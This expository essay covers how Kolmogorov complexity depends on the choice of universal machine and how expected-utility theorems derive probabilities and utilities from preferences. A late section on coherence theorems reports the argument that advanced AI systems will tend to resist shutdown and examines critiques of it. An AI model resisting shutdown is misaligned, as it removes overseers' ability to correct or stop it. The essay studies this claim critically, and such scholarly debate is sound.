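Suppose x has complexity 100 and y has complexity 120 on one machine, and the constant for a second machine is 50. On the second machine, x could have complexity 130 and y 90, which reverses their order, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either ranking. If the complexities were 1,000,000 and 1,200,000, the order would stay the same, since 50 bits would change each by at most 0.005 per cent.

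But the constant depends on the pair of machines, and no single bound holds for all pairs. In *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, Müller takes an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, and a string s of a million random bits. He then defines U_bad, on which the program 0 prints s and any program 1p does what p does on U_nice. U_bad is also universal. It gives s a complexity of 1 bit instead of about a million, and gives every other string a complexity exactly one bit higher than U_nice does. The same construction can make any chosen string simple, so for any two strings, some universal machine ranks the first as simpler and another ranks the second as simpler.

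Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could pick a machine without "explicit arbitrariness". But he supposed that reasonable choices would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. In experiments at Moscow State University, people guessed how literary texts continued, and their success gave upper estimates of between 0.9 and 1.4 bits per character. At 1 bit per character, a novel of three million characters has a complexity of three million bits, and a difference of 300 bits is 0.01 per cent of that. Kolmogorov thought the idea did not apply to very short strings, and that it was meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100.

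Kolmogorov's guess of hundreds of bits looks plausible for languages designed to be tiny, but too low for the ones people program in. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects the available evidence. In 1977 Leonid Levin described a specific machine and thought the complexities it gives would differ from those of other natural machines by a few hundred bits at most, perhaps only several tens. John Tromp later built a 425-bit universal program in combinatory logic, a very spare language, and one of the standard inequalities then holds with a constant of 1,876. In the days of 8-bit computers, however, an interpreter for a language like Pascal took up several kilobytes, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

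Even a hundred bits can be far too many when the complexity appears in an exponent, as it does in one account of statistical evidence. Any particular sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has probability 2^−1000, yet 1,000 heads in a row would convince anyone that the coin is not fair, while a typical jumble wouldn't. The account that Bauwens and colleagues discuss is that the run of heads is an improbable event with a short description. To allow for the number of equally simple events, one multiplies the probability by 2 to the power of the complexity. A sequence of 1,000 tosses with complexity 980 then gets a p-value of 2^−20, or about one in a million. On a machine that puts its complexity at 1,000, the p-value is 1, and there is no evidence against the coin at all. Levin had such exponents in mind when he wrote that an acceptable constant could be only tens of bits. (Shane Legg and Marcus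 Hutter's measure of machine intelligence, which weights environments by their simplicity, has the same exponent.)

### Optimal and universal machines

Textbooks differ on which machines qualify. Some require only an *optimal* machine, one whose complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Others require a universal machine, which can simulate any other machine when given a suitable prefix before the program. The proof above shows that universal machines are optimal, but the converse is false. For example, a universal machine can be modified so that every program must start with an extra 1 or 01, whichever makes the total length even. This adds at most two bits to each program, so the new machine is still optimal. But it isn't universal, because it accepts no programs of odd length. To simulate a machine that copies its input, using some prefix v, it would have to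 accept both v0 and v00, and one of these has odd length.

One might hope that the stronger requirement would at least narrow down the candidates for "the" complexity. Bauwens and colleagues prove that it doesn't. For every optimal machine D there is a universal machine that gives every string exactly the same complexity. The proof finds some programs that D can spare:

1. A program that begins with d zeros is compressible. One can replace the zeros with the number d, which takes about 2 log d bits.
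2. If such a program were the shortest one for some string y, this compression would yield a description of y that is shorter still, by nearly d bits. Since D is optimal, it has a program for y within a constant of that length, which is a contradiction once d is large. So no program beginning with d zeros is ever the shortest.
3. One can therefore change what these programs do. Let d zeros followed by z do whatever z does on some universal machine. D has now become universal.
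4. No complexity has risen, because every shortest program still works. None has fallen either, provided d is large enough, because the universal machine beats the old D by at most a constant and now has to spend d extra bits.

So requiring universality excludes some machines but leaves the same set of complexity functions. The same holds for *prefix complexity*, a variant in which no valid program is the beginning of another. The distinction between universal and optimal machines matters only for statements about the programs themselves. For example, the probability that a prefix machine prints x when its input is random always has random digits if the machine is universal, but is an exact power of 2 for some optimal machines.

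One can also design a machine to keep the constants small. Bauwens and colleagues construct an optimal machine on which many standard inequalities hold with constants of 10, 20 or 30 bits. They do this by reserving a ten-bit code for each operation the inequalities need, though the choice of which operations get a code is still arbitrary.

### Theorems that depend on the machine

Most theorems about complexity don't depend on the choice of universal machine U. The complexity of a pair of strings of length at most n is no more than the sum of their complexities plus a multiple of log n, and changing the machine only adds a constant, which the logarithmic term absorbs. The usual proof that no program can compute C_U also shows that no program can compute it to within a constant. Some exact statements don't depend on the machine either. For every n, some n-bit string has complexity at least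 n, because there are 2^n such strings and, on any machine, only 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits.

Other statements change with the machine. On some universal machines every complexity is an even number, and on others every complexity is odd. This looks like a harmless curiosity until one sees what Milovanov (2024), in *On the computational power of C-random strings*, does with it. The *halting problem* is to say which programs eventually stop, and no program can solve it. Start with a machine E whose complexities are all even, and define U by two rules:

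- the program 00p prints whatever p prints on E;
- the program 1p prints the same string, but only if that string, read as a program, halts. (U checks by running it, and if it never halts, neither does U.)

If x halts, its shortest program on U starts with 1 and has odd length. If x doesn't halt, only programs starting with 00 are available, and the length is even. Anyone who could look up the complexity of x on U could therefore tell whether x halts by checking whether the number is odd or even, although no algorithm can decide this for every x. The complexities on U and E never differ by more than two bits, but that bound applies to each string separately, so the differences across infinitely many strings can still hold the answers to an unsolvable problem.

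Milovanov's main theorem assumes only a list of the *random* strings, those with complexity no less than their length. Kummer had shown that on every universal machine such a list is enough to solve the halting problem, with no limit on running time. Milovanov builds a machine on which the list is enough to solve the problem in polynomial time (within some fixed power of the input's length). To test whether a program x halts, the procedure mixes x with random bits to form a nearly incompressible fingerprint. The machine has a specially short program for the fingerprint followed by nine zeros only if x halts, so comparing the fingerprint with and without the zeros shows whether x halts.

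In *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, Milovanov (2026) constructs a universal machine for which no polynomial-time procedure can solve the halting problem, even if it can query the complexity of any string. The machine simulates an optimal machine with programs d bits longer, and it has additional programs that lower the complexity of selected strings. A fast solution to the halting problem would give a fast way to count the strings of complexity at most m by binary search. Milovanov selects the strings so that every polynomial-time procedure gets this count wrong for some m.

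What a computer could do quickly with a list of the random strings therefore depends on which universal machine defines randomness. *Random strings and tt-degrees of Turing complete C.E. sets* (2014) notes that one cannot call even a single string random without specifying a machine. Researchers can avoid this dependence by asking only what holds for every machine. For prefix complexity, they have shown that if a problem can be solved in polynomial time from the random strings of *every* universal machine, then an ordinary program can solve it without those strings, given exponential memory.

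### Müller's random walk among machines

Müller tried to replace the choice of machine with an average over all machines, in which contrived ones would have little weight. He started from the asymmetry between U_nice and U_bad. U_bad can imitate U_nice with a one-bit prefix, but U_nice needs a prefix of about a million bits to imitate U_bad, because the prefix has to contain s. If contrived machines are generally hard to imitate, machines that imitate one another at random should mostly end up imitating natural ones.

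A random walk among universal machines makes this exact. Fixing the first bit of a universal machine's input gives a machine that acts on the rest of the input, and this new machine is also universal for at least one of the bit's two values. For example, fixing the first bit as 1 turns U_bad into U_nice. At each step of the walk, a coin toss picks the bit, unless only one value leads to a universal machine. If the walk had a *stationary distribution*, meaning that in the long run it spent a definite share of its time at each machine, those shares could serve as the weights without anyone having to choose them.

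It has none. Müller constructs a sequence of universal machines M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on, in which M_i reads i bits and turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all zeros, and into M_{i+1} otherwise. The chance of leaving the sequence is 1/2 at M_1, 1/4 at M_2, 1/8 at M_3, and it keeps halving. The chance of never leaving is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …,

which is about 0.289. So a walk that starts at M_1 has at least a 29 per cent chance of never coming back. Every universal machine can reach every other, and in such a walk this is enough to make the long-run share of every machine zero. Weights that are all zero can't add up to one. Müller likens M_1 to a computer virus, since each machine in the sequence mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

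A second proof shows more clearly why the attempt failed. It pairs each machine with a twin that prints the same strings with 0s and 1s swapped. The twins imitate each other exactly as the originals do, so the walk gives a machine and its twin the same probability, and the string 10111 must be as probable as 01000. The same argument works for every computable way of relabelling the outputs. Each string therefore has the same probability as infinitely many others, so that probability must again be zero. Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but relabelling their outputs gives another set that is an equally good choice.

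Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail, because people can always rename the objects that the strings describe. For example, someone can record the state of a gas with the positions before or after the velocities, and the two strings will differ in complexity. The theorems cover only the random walk, and the wider conclusion rests on analogy. That conclusion seems right for any method that treats all computable relabellings alike. A physicist can still use a preferred encoding, but the reason for preferring it has to come from physics, not the theory of computation.

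### Agreement with other definitions

Whether an infinite sequence of bits is random does not depend on the machine. The sequence is random if there is some constant c such that, for every n, its first n bits have a prefix complexity of at least n − c. Changing the machine may change the value of c, but it does not affect whether such a constant exists.

Per Martin-Löf had defined a sequence as random if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind, such as a test for too many 1s. His definition doesn't mention program length, but it picks out exactly the same sequences as the definition that does, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* discusses as Schnorr's theorem. A third definition, under which a sequence is random if no betting strategy can win without limit against it, agrees with both if one allows the right class of strategies.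 Shafer and Shen credit Claus-Peter Schnorr, Levin and others with working out these relations in the 1970s.

The match with Martin-Löf's tests is better evidence for the concept than the invariance theorem, and it can also settle the choice between plain and prefix complexity. The invariance theorem can't, because it holds for both, even though the gap between them can grow with the logarithm of a string's length. With plain complexity, no infinite sequence would meet the definition above. The opening bits of any sequence, read as a number, give the length of some later stretch, so a program that contains only that stretch can recover the opening bits from its length. The match therefore favours the prefix version, at least for defining randomness.

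Researchers dispute how much this agreement proves. Some hold that these definitions capture the true notion of randomness. *Randomness* (2015) calls this claim the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis and compares it to the Church–Turing thesis about algorithms, since neither can be proved. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) also treats the many natural, equivalent definitions as a sign of robustness. But it lists several rival notions, including Schnorr randomness and 2-randomness, and some of these also have several equivalent definitions. Equivalence is therefore good evidence that a concept is stable, but weaker evidence that it is the one people had in mind.

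Complexity also agrees with Shannon entropy where both apply. Semenov and colleagues consider a coin that lands heads two times in three. One can describe 1,000 tosses by giving the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits, and then the position of the sequence in a list of all sequences with that many heads, which takes about 913 bits. The total is close to the entropy of the 1,000 tosses, which is about 918 bits. With high probability, no description is much shorter.

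Mathematicians use incompressible objects to prove theorems that have nothing to do with programs. Suppose 1,000 players each play all the others once. Some set of results contains no group of 22 who can be ranked so that everyone beat all those below them. An incompressible set of results has this property, because if it contained such a group, one could save 11 bits by listing the 22 players in order, at 10 bits each, and leaving out the 231 games among them. Bauwens and colleagues point out a gap in this textbook argument: on a universal machine, the constant could cancel the 11-bit saving. Using a machine made for this one type of description closes the gap, and the argument is then just counting. Other uses of complexity are harder to replace. For one problem about aggregating opinions, complexity gives a bound of order t^(1/2), where the standard tools of learning theory give t^(2/3),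 and Bauwens and colleagues know of no proof that avoids complexity.

The definition ignores computation time. The largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1 has a very short description, and so a low complexity, although finding it takes a great deal of work. Kolmogorov called this an important disadvantage and planned to study complexity under a limit on the difficulty of the computation. Charles Bennett later observed that a gas and a perfect crystal both seem trivial, while a human body or the digits of π contain signs of a long history. Yet Kolmogorov complexity is highest for the gas and very low for the digits of π. Bennett's alternative, *logical depth*, is roughly the time that a near-shortest program takes to run. Running times depend on the type of computer, and Semenov and colleagues write that there is no "right" model for measuring them. The choice of computer becomes negligible only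 for time limits that grow faster than any computable function.

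## Utility functions and the theorems that derive them from preferences

A person can easily say that they would rather go camping than stay at home, but not by how much. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's choices among gambles can be used to put numbers on their preferences. Because of their theorem and its successors, economists and many AI researchers describe a rational agent as one that maximizes *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Unlike the axioms of entropy, which are requirements on a measure, the axioms in these theorems are requirements on a person, so someone has to argue that a reasonable person would meet them.

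### Measuring utility with gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns gambles with known probabilities. A common modern version has four axioms. The first two, completeness and transitivity, now apply to gambles as well as to sure options. The third, continuity, requires that if someone prefers P to Q and Q to R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q to that person. The fourth, independence, requires that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two the person prefers.

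Suppose Dana's best possible weekend is a trip to Paris, the worst is staying at home, and camping is somewhere between. We can assign Paris a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. The continuity axiom implies that camping is exactly as good for Dana as some gamble between Paris and home. If that gamble has a 60 per cent chance of Paris, camping has a utility of 0.6.

Independence lets us replace camping with the equally good 60 per cent chance of Paris, so an even chance of camping or staying at home is as good to Dana as a 30 per cent chance of Paris. Its expected utility is also 0.3. Any other gamble on these weekends reduces to a chance of Paris in the same way. Dana prefers whichever gamble gives the higher chance, and so chooses as if maximizing expected utility.

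The values 0 for home and 1 for Paris were arbitrary. If home had 10 and Paris 60, camping would have 40, and every comparison between gambles would be the same. Once the values for home and Paris are chosen, the value for camping is fixed, because it has to lie 60 per cent of the way from home to Paris. But the scales of two people have no common unit, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether Dana wants to see Paris more than Ben does.

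Utility in this sense differs from enjoyment. Dana might expect to enjoy camping half as much as Paris and still give it a utility of 0.6 because she dislikes risk. Kendiukhov (2026), in *On The Independence Axiom*, warns that people often confuse the two, and then take the theorem to mean that a rational person averages how good each outcome would feel.

### Savage's theorem: probabilities from preferences

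Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in roulette. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive them from preferences too. His theory starts with preferences among *acts*, such as bets, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. Someone who would rather win 100 dollars if it rains than win 100 dollars if the train is late presumably thinks rain is more likely. Comparing bets on rain with bets on runs of coin tosses in the same way narrows the probability of rain down to a number. If someone's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a single probability function and a utility function that is unique up to its zero point and unit.

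Deriving a utility function from preferences among acts requires people to have preferences among all possible acts, meaning every way of assigning outcomes to states. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that nobody is ever in a position to perform most of these acts, such as one that provides a picnic in the sun whatever the weather.

The uniqueness also depends on the convention that utilities don't vary with the state. Suppose Savage's method gives rain a probability of 1/2, with 100 dollars worth 1 in any weather. The same preferences fit a probability of 1/3 for rain if the money is worth 1.5 in the rain and 0.75 when it is dry, because the products of probability and utility are still 1/2 each. Savage's theorem excludes this alternative only because of the convention, and the alternative may be the true description of someone who needs cash more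 when it rains.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that tests independence. In a common version, the person draws one of 100 tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

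Most people prefer A to B and D to C. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so the two choices are identical once the last column is covered. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. No utility function can fit most people's preferences, since preferring A to B means that 0.11 u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(nothing), and preferring D to C means that it is smaller.

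Savage regarded this as human error. Others defend both the people and the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing with B hurts more than winning nothing with D, because it means having turned down a sure million. If "nothing, with regret" is a separate outcome, the choices violate no axiom. Kendiukhov replies that this defence could excuse any choices, so the axiom would rule nothing out. A reader of the post suggested testing for regret by giving the money to a charity and never telling the chooser the result. Another reader answered that they would still pick A and D.

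Kendiukhov thinks the usual answers to the Allais choices are rational because people should judge their total exposure to risk. On this view, someone with a large safety net can afford to gamble, while someone without one should be careful. But as one reader pointed out, the usual answers follow the opposite pattern. People play safe in the first choice, where tickets 12 to 100 pay a million either way, and gamble in the second, where those tickets pay nothing.

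There is a good argument for the axiom. Each option amounts to an 11 per cent chance of one prize and an 89 per cent chance of another. In A and C the first prize is a sure million. In B and D it is a gamble with ten chances in eleven of winning 5 million. Suppose someone would prefer the sure million if offered just these two prizes, but still chooses D over C. If C paid one cent more on tickets 12 to 100, they would surely still choose D, although they would now think both of its parts worse than the corresponding parts of C. If they would instead prefer the gamble, adding a cent to B on the same tickets creates the same problem for their choice of A.

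In *Independence axiom*, Pruss (2023) derives independence from the principle that if gamble L is worse than M and K is worse than N, then a mixture of L and K can't be better than the same mixture of M and N. The other premises mostly concern dominance and small improvements. Pruss's principle is nearly as strong as independence, so someone who thinks that a gamble's value depends on how its parts fit together will reject both. They then have to accept that replacing both gambles in a mixture with better ones can make the mixture worse.

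### Rival rules, and rival beliefs behind the same choices

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* permits the Allais choices. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose r(p) = p², with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for a million and 2 for 5 million. Then A is worth 1. B is worth 0.99² for the first million plus 0.10² for the step up to five, or 0.9901. C is worth 0.11², or 0.0121, and D is worth 2 × 0.10², or 0.02. So A ranks above B, and D ranks above C. With r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

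Buchak's rule has its own representation theorem. According to Easwaran, Buchak takes a set of axioms for expected utility and weakens only the one about trade-offs, restricting it to acts that rank the states in the same order. Ergodicity economics offers another rival, in which agents maximize the long-run growth rate of their wealth. In *Expected Growth Criterion*, Lawson (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such preferences, again with a uniqueness result. As with the Rényi and Tsallis entropies, each candidate is the only one that meets its own axioms, so we can't use the theorems to choose between them.

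Even with the axioms fixed, more than one description fits. The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed this in 2000 with degrees of belief that run from 1 to 10. Replace each probability p with b = 9p + 1. A 30 per cent chance of rain becomes a belief of 3.7, and the 70 per cent chance of a dry day becomes 7.3. These add up to 11, although a certainty gets only 10, so they are not probabilities. Suppose that taking an umbrella has utility 5 in the rain and 6 when it is dry, while leaving it at home has 0 and 10. Expected utility gives 5.7 for taking it and 7 for leaving it. Someone with Zynda's beliefs can use another rule, which multiplies each utility by its degree of belief, adds up the results and subtracts the plain sum of the utilities:

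- taking it: 3.7 × 5 + 7.3 × 6 − 11 = 51.3
- leaving it: 3.7 × 0 + 7.3 × 10 − 10 = 63

These are exactly nine times the expected utilities. The same is true of every other decision, so nobody could tell from a person's choices which rule they followed. Savage's theorem shows that only one *probability* function fits the preferences when the rule is expected utility. It doesn't cover other kinds of belief combined with other rules.

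Zynda's numbers may look like a change of scale, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, with the rule adjusted to match. Whether two such descriptions are equivalent depends on what beliefs are supposed to explain. If beliefs are only supposed to predict choices, the descriptions are equivalent because they predict the same ones.

### Meacham and Weisberg against the theorems

In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011, earlier titled *Rejecting Representationalism*), Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems that derive utility functions from preferences can neither define belief and desire nor show that people ought to maximize expected utility.

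They mainly object that a theorem about how we *can* describe someone doesn't show what the person is like. We can describe a cash machine as a hardworking bank clerk, but it has no work ethic. Suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility, and then acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his old preferences. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, even though they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

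Real people also break the axioms. Many will drive across town to pay 40 dollars instead of 50 for groceries, but not to pay 2,285 instead of 2,295 for a computer. Meacham and Weisberg argue that even as an approximate description of people, the theorem does worse than prospect theory and similar models. Psychologists have also never found anyone who obeys the axioms, which weakens the defense that the theorem would describe anyone who did.

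The remaining option is to define belief and utility as whatever the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg judge this by Carnap's criteria for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. The new concepts are exact and simple, but not similar enough to the old ones, because people who violate the axioms would have no beliefs or desires. The new concepts would also not be fruitful, because anyone who had utilities in the new sense would maximize them by definition, so advice to maximize them would be pointless.

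The axioms also fail to justify maximizing expected utility. If people ought to satisfy them, it follows at most that people ought to be *describable* as maximizing expected utility. Suppose Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. He still meets this requirement if all his choices fit those of some puritan who maximizes expected utility. One could conclude only that people should choose *as if* they maximized expected utility, but this tells them little more than to satisfy the axioms, which was the premise.

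David Christensen proposed a further norm to close the gap. It says that someone more confident of B than of A ought to prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize if it depends on A. Meacham and Weisberg point out that this constrains only how a person's degrees of confidence are ordered. They replace each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 1/2 into 0 and 9/10 into 8. The new numbers violate every axiom of probability but keep the same order, so they satisfy Christensen's norm.

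Zynda would accept this, because he holds that only the features shared by all the fitting descriptions are real. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much. Nobody has to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien. Deciding whether Bush or Dick Cheney is more likely to be an alien takes longer, presumably because the gap in confidence is smaller. If only the order of confidence were real, the gap would have no size that could explain the difference.

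Their case is strong against anyone who treats the theorem as a definition, but much weaker against the ordinary use of choices as evidence about what people believe and want.

### Easwaran's route from utilities to preferences

Easwaran works in the opposite direction, taking probabilities and utilities as given and deriving the preferences a person ought to have. The derivation starts from dominance, the principle that one should prefer an act that gives a better outcome in every state. Dominance alone can't compare an act that pays $10 if a Democrat wins an election and $30 otherwise with an act that pays $20 either way.

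A rule about trade-offs extends dominance. If two states are equally probable, improving the outcome in one and worsening it by the same amount in the other leaves the act equally good. Suppose that two election results are equally likely and that each dollar is worth the same. An act that pays $11 under one result and $31 under the other is as good as one that pays $21 under both, which dominates one that pays $20 under both. Easwaran proves that, when probabilities are finely divisible, repeated steps of this kind yield every strict preference that expected utility theory implies between acts that have bounded utilities and are defined on the same states.

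The method also works in some cases where expected utility doesn't. In the St Petersburg game, the possible prizes keep doubling as their probabilities halve, so the expected value is infinite. Adding a coin toss that wins $3 or loses $1 leaves it infinite, so comparing expected values doesn't show that the addition helps. But moving $1.50 from the winning tosses to the losing ones makes the new game better than the original in every state, by $1.50 if the toss wins and $0.50 if it loses.

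This route avoids Meacham and Weisberg's objections because it doesn't try to extract anyone's beliefs from their choices. But it requires facts about how much better one outcome is than another, which are just what von Neumann and Morgenstern derived. Easwaran leaves open where these facts come from and grants that the answer may lead back to a representation theorem. Buchak disagrees with the trade-off rule, since a cautious person may care more about improving the worse result than the better one. Easwaran suspects that a modified rule would yield Buchak's theory instead.

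The best evidence for entropy was the coding theorem, because coding does not appear in the axioms. The nearest equivalent for expected utility is the law of large numbers. Over many independent gambles, total utility almost certainly comes close to the sum of the expected utilities, so someone who always picks the higher expected utility almost certainly ends up with more. Easwaran replies that this does not justify a single choice, and that no finite number of gambles makes the result certain. Preferring whatever will *almost certainly* turn out better is also a risky principle, because it favours accepting a small chance of ruin for a tiny gain. The law therefore supports maximizing expected utility much more strongly for an insurer with a million similar policies than for someone making a one-off decision.

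### Many theorems pointing the same way

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, argues that many theorems, starting from different assumptions, all lead to probabilities and expected utility, and that no rival structure has as many theorems leading to it. Similar agreement was good evidence in defining random sequences, where criteria based on program length and on statistical tests picked out the same sequences. The strength of the evidence here depends on whether the theorems are independent.

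Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem* concerns choices between options whose utility depends on an unknown state. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases. Treatment A has utility 10 against the first and 0 against the second, and B the reverse. Treatment C has utility 4 against either. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B gives an average of 5 whichever disease the patient has, so it beats C against both diseases, and C is not the best choice for any probabilities of the diseases. If C had utility 6 against either, no option or mixture would beat it against both diseases, and it would be the best choice for any probability of the first disease between 40 and 60 per cent. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, any option that no other option or mixture beats in every state maximizes expected utility for *some* set of probabilities. As the example shows, those probabilities need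 not be unique.

The physicist Richard Cox's theorem of 1946 concerns beliefs alone. It assumes that a degree of belief is a real number, that the belief in "not V" depends only on the belief in V, and that the belief in "V and W" depends only on the belief in V and the belief in W given V. Informally, the theorem states that such beliefs must be probabilities, up to a change of scale. (Zynda's beliefs from 1 to 10 count as probabilities in this sense.)

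| Theorem | Takes for granted | Derives |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | probabilities, complete preferences | utilities |
| Savage | complete preferences among all acts | probabilities and utilities |
| Complete class | utilities, averaging over coin tosses | some probabilities, not always unique |
| Cox | beliefs measured by real numbers | probabilities, up to scale |

Cox's theorem turned out to need more than this. In *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that it fails when there are only finitely many possibilities. The trouble lies in one step of the proof. Let F be the function that combines the belief in V with the belief in W given V. Someone can work out their belief in a flood by combining three beliefs: in rain, in heavy rain given rain, and in a flood given heavy rain. They can combine either the first two or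 the last two to begin with, and the answers must agree, so

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

A smooth function that satisfies this equation for *all* numbers is multiplication after a change of scale, and the rest of the proof builds on that. But the flood argument establishes the equation only for triples of beliefs that someone has. With finitely many events there are finitely many such triples, and F can fail to satisfy the equation elsewhere. Halpern constructed an example in which F and the rule for "not" are infinitely differentiable, yet no change of scale turns the beliefs into probabilities.

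In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern (1999) corrected his earlier claim that Cox had overlooked the problem. Cox's 1946 paper explicitly assumed that the equation holds for all numbers. Halpern thought this made the theorem, if anything, less persuasive, because the equation and smoothness together already force F to be multiplication, whatever one thinks about belief.

The known repairs either assume such equations outright or require the events to be so varied that their degrees of belief come arbitrarily close to every value. One way to do this is to add imaginary coin tosses to the events of interest. That seems a mild requirement, but Halpern objects that it extends the theory to events nobody wanted to consider.

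Savage used the same device to defend one of his own axioms, so the two theorems share this assumption. A more important shared assumption is comparability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern and Savage assume it outright. Halpern notes that Cox assumes it too, because he represents plausibility with real numbers, and of any two real numbers one is at least as large as the other. The complete class theorem assumes it for outcomes by starting from utilities. Someone who thinks that two careers, or two remote possibilities, can be impossible to rank has a reason to reject all four theorems. The complete class theorem also can't support independence, because it already uses averages to evaluate coin tosses. The theorems agree partly because they share assumptions, so together they are stronger evidence than one theorem but much weaker evidence than four separate ones.

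### Whether there are coherence theorems

AI safety researchers have used these theorems to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that an agent that does not maximize expected utility will pursue *dominated* strategies, meaning ones that are worse than some other available strategy, and that capable agents will learn to avoid these. Some conclude that advanced AI systems are likely to resist being shut down. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that no theorem establishes the first claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, states that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms, which do not involve dominated strategies.

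One can try to supply the link one axiom at a time, and completeness is the hardest axiom to do this for. Suppose that someone can't rank a career in the army against one in the priesthood, and that adding 1,000 dollars to either doesn't settle it. They are offered the army plus 1,000 dollars. They swap this offer for the priesthood, and then swap the priesthood for the army without the money. Neither swap gives them something they consider worse than what they held, but together the swaps lose them 1,000 dollars. They can avoid this loss without completing their preferences if they refuse any option that is worse than one they have already given up.

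Critics complained that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly in *There are no coherence theorems*. On a looser definition, the term covers any theorem showing that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour, and several theorems qualify. One reader added that Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness. The complaint about the definition seems fair, but accepting it doesn't justify the prediction about AI systems, which depends on expected utility in particular.

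Wentworth replies that the important theorems are the ones that derive probabilities from behaviour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem instead takes probabilities as inputs, which he says makes sense in a casino but not in most of life. The complete class theorem comes closest to what Thornley asked for, since it starts from options that no other option beats. But it also starts from utilities, so it doesn't cover someone who can't rank the army and the priesthood.

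The theorems also leave open what counts as an outcome. If a robot does nothing but twitch, we can assign utility 1 to every complete history of the world in which it responds exactly as it in fact would, and 0 to every other history. The robot then maximizes expected utility perfectly, and the same method works for any behaviour. It extends the regret defence of the Allais choices, which counts regret as part of the outcome, by counting the whole history. Someone who pays for taxis from one town to a second, on to a third and back to the first looks irrational only if we assume that they care about where they end up and not about the ride. Predictions about shutdown therefore depend on a further assumption, which the theorems do not supply, that an AI system's utility concerns something narrower than whole histories, such as how much money it has at the end.

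### The 2026 dispute over independence

In a March 2026 post, Kendiukhov compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers tried for centuries to prove until some dropped it and found other consistent geometries. Kendiukhov treats a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond as the best argument for the axiom. Hammond proved that independence holds if people who make choices in stages carry out their plans and, at each stage, consider only what can still happen. He called the second condition consequentialism.

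The Allais choices show how someone who violates independence can lose money. Suppose a first draw reveals only whether the ticket is numbered 1 to 11. Before the draw, a person who holds C but prefers D pays a little to switch. If the ticket is among the eleven, C now gives a sure million, and D gives ten chances in eleven of 5 million. The person prefers the sure million and pays again to switch back, so they have paid twice and hold the same option they started with.

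Kendiukhov points out that the person can escape by giving up consequentialism instead of adopting independence. A *resolute* chooser, in the philosopher Edward McClennen's sense, picks the best overall plan and sticks to D after the draw. The post also claimed that a *sophisticated* chooser, who foresees the later switch and plans around it, is safe. A reader objected that this chooser may still pay for something they could have had for free, and Kendiukhov conceded that they can end up with a worse plan than one available to them. The same reader cited Johan Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice. After the draw, the resolute chooser either acts against their present preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed them and so is no longer defending the preferences they started with.

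Kendiukhov's answer relies on ergodicity economics. Suppose a bet multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Each round raises expected wealth by 5 per cent, so a player who starts with $100 has an expected wealth of about $13,150 after 100 rounds. But a player who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 ends with 52 cents. Someone who maximizes long-run growth refuses the bet. Kendiukhov argues that this person cares about the whole course of their wealth at every stage, so they never act against their preferences and never have to change them. A reader replied that people who satisfy independence also stick to their plans. To show that growth maximizers are resolute in McClennen's sense, the post would have to include a case where they keep to a plan they would reject if they chose afresh, and the reader found none.

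Kendiukhov also turns the argument from many theorems against expected utility. Several research programmes, including prospect theory and rank-dependent utility (the family to which Buchak's theory belongs), gave up independence, which Kendiukhov takes as a sign that the axiom is too strong. The objection to this was that researchers mostly proposed those theories to describe how people behave, not how they should. Kendiukhov also cites updateless decision theory, developed in the alignment community, in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance and does not revise it after making observations. One commenter recalled that the theory came partly from asking what happens without independence. But the original version still maximized expected utility when choosing among policies, so it doesn't show that independence is unnecessary at that level.

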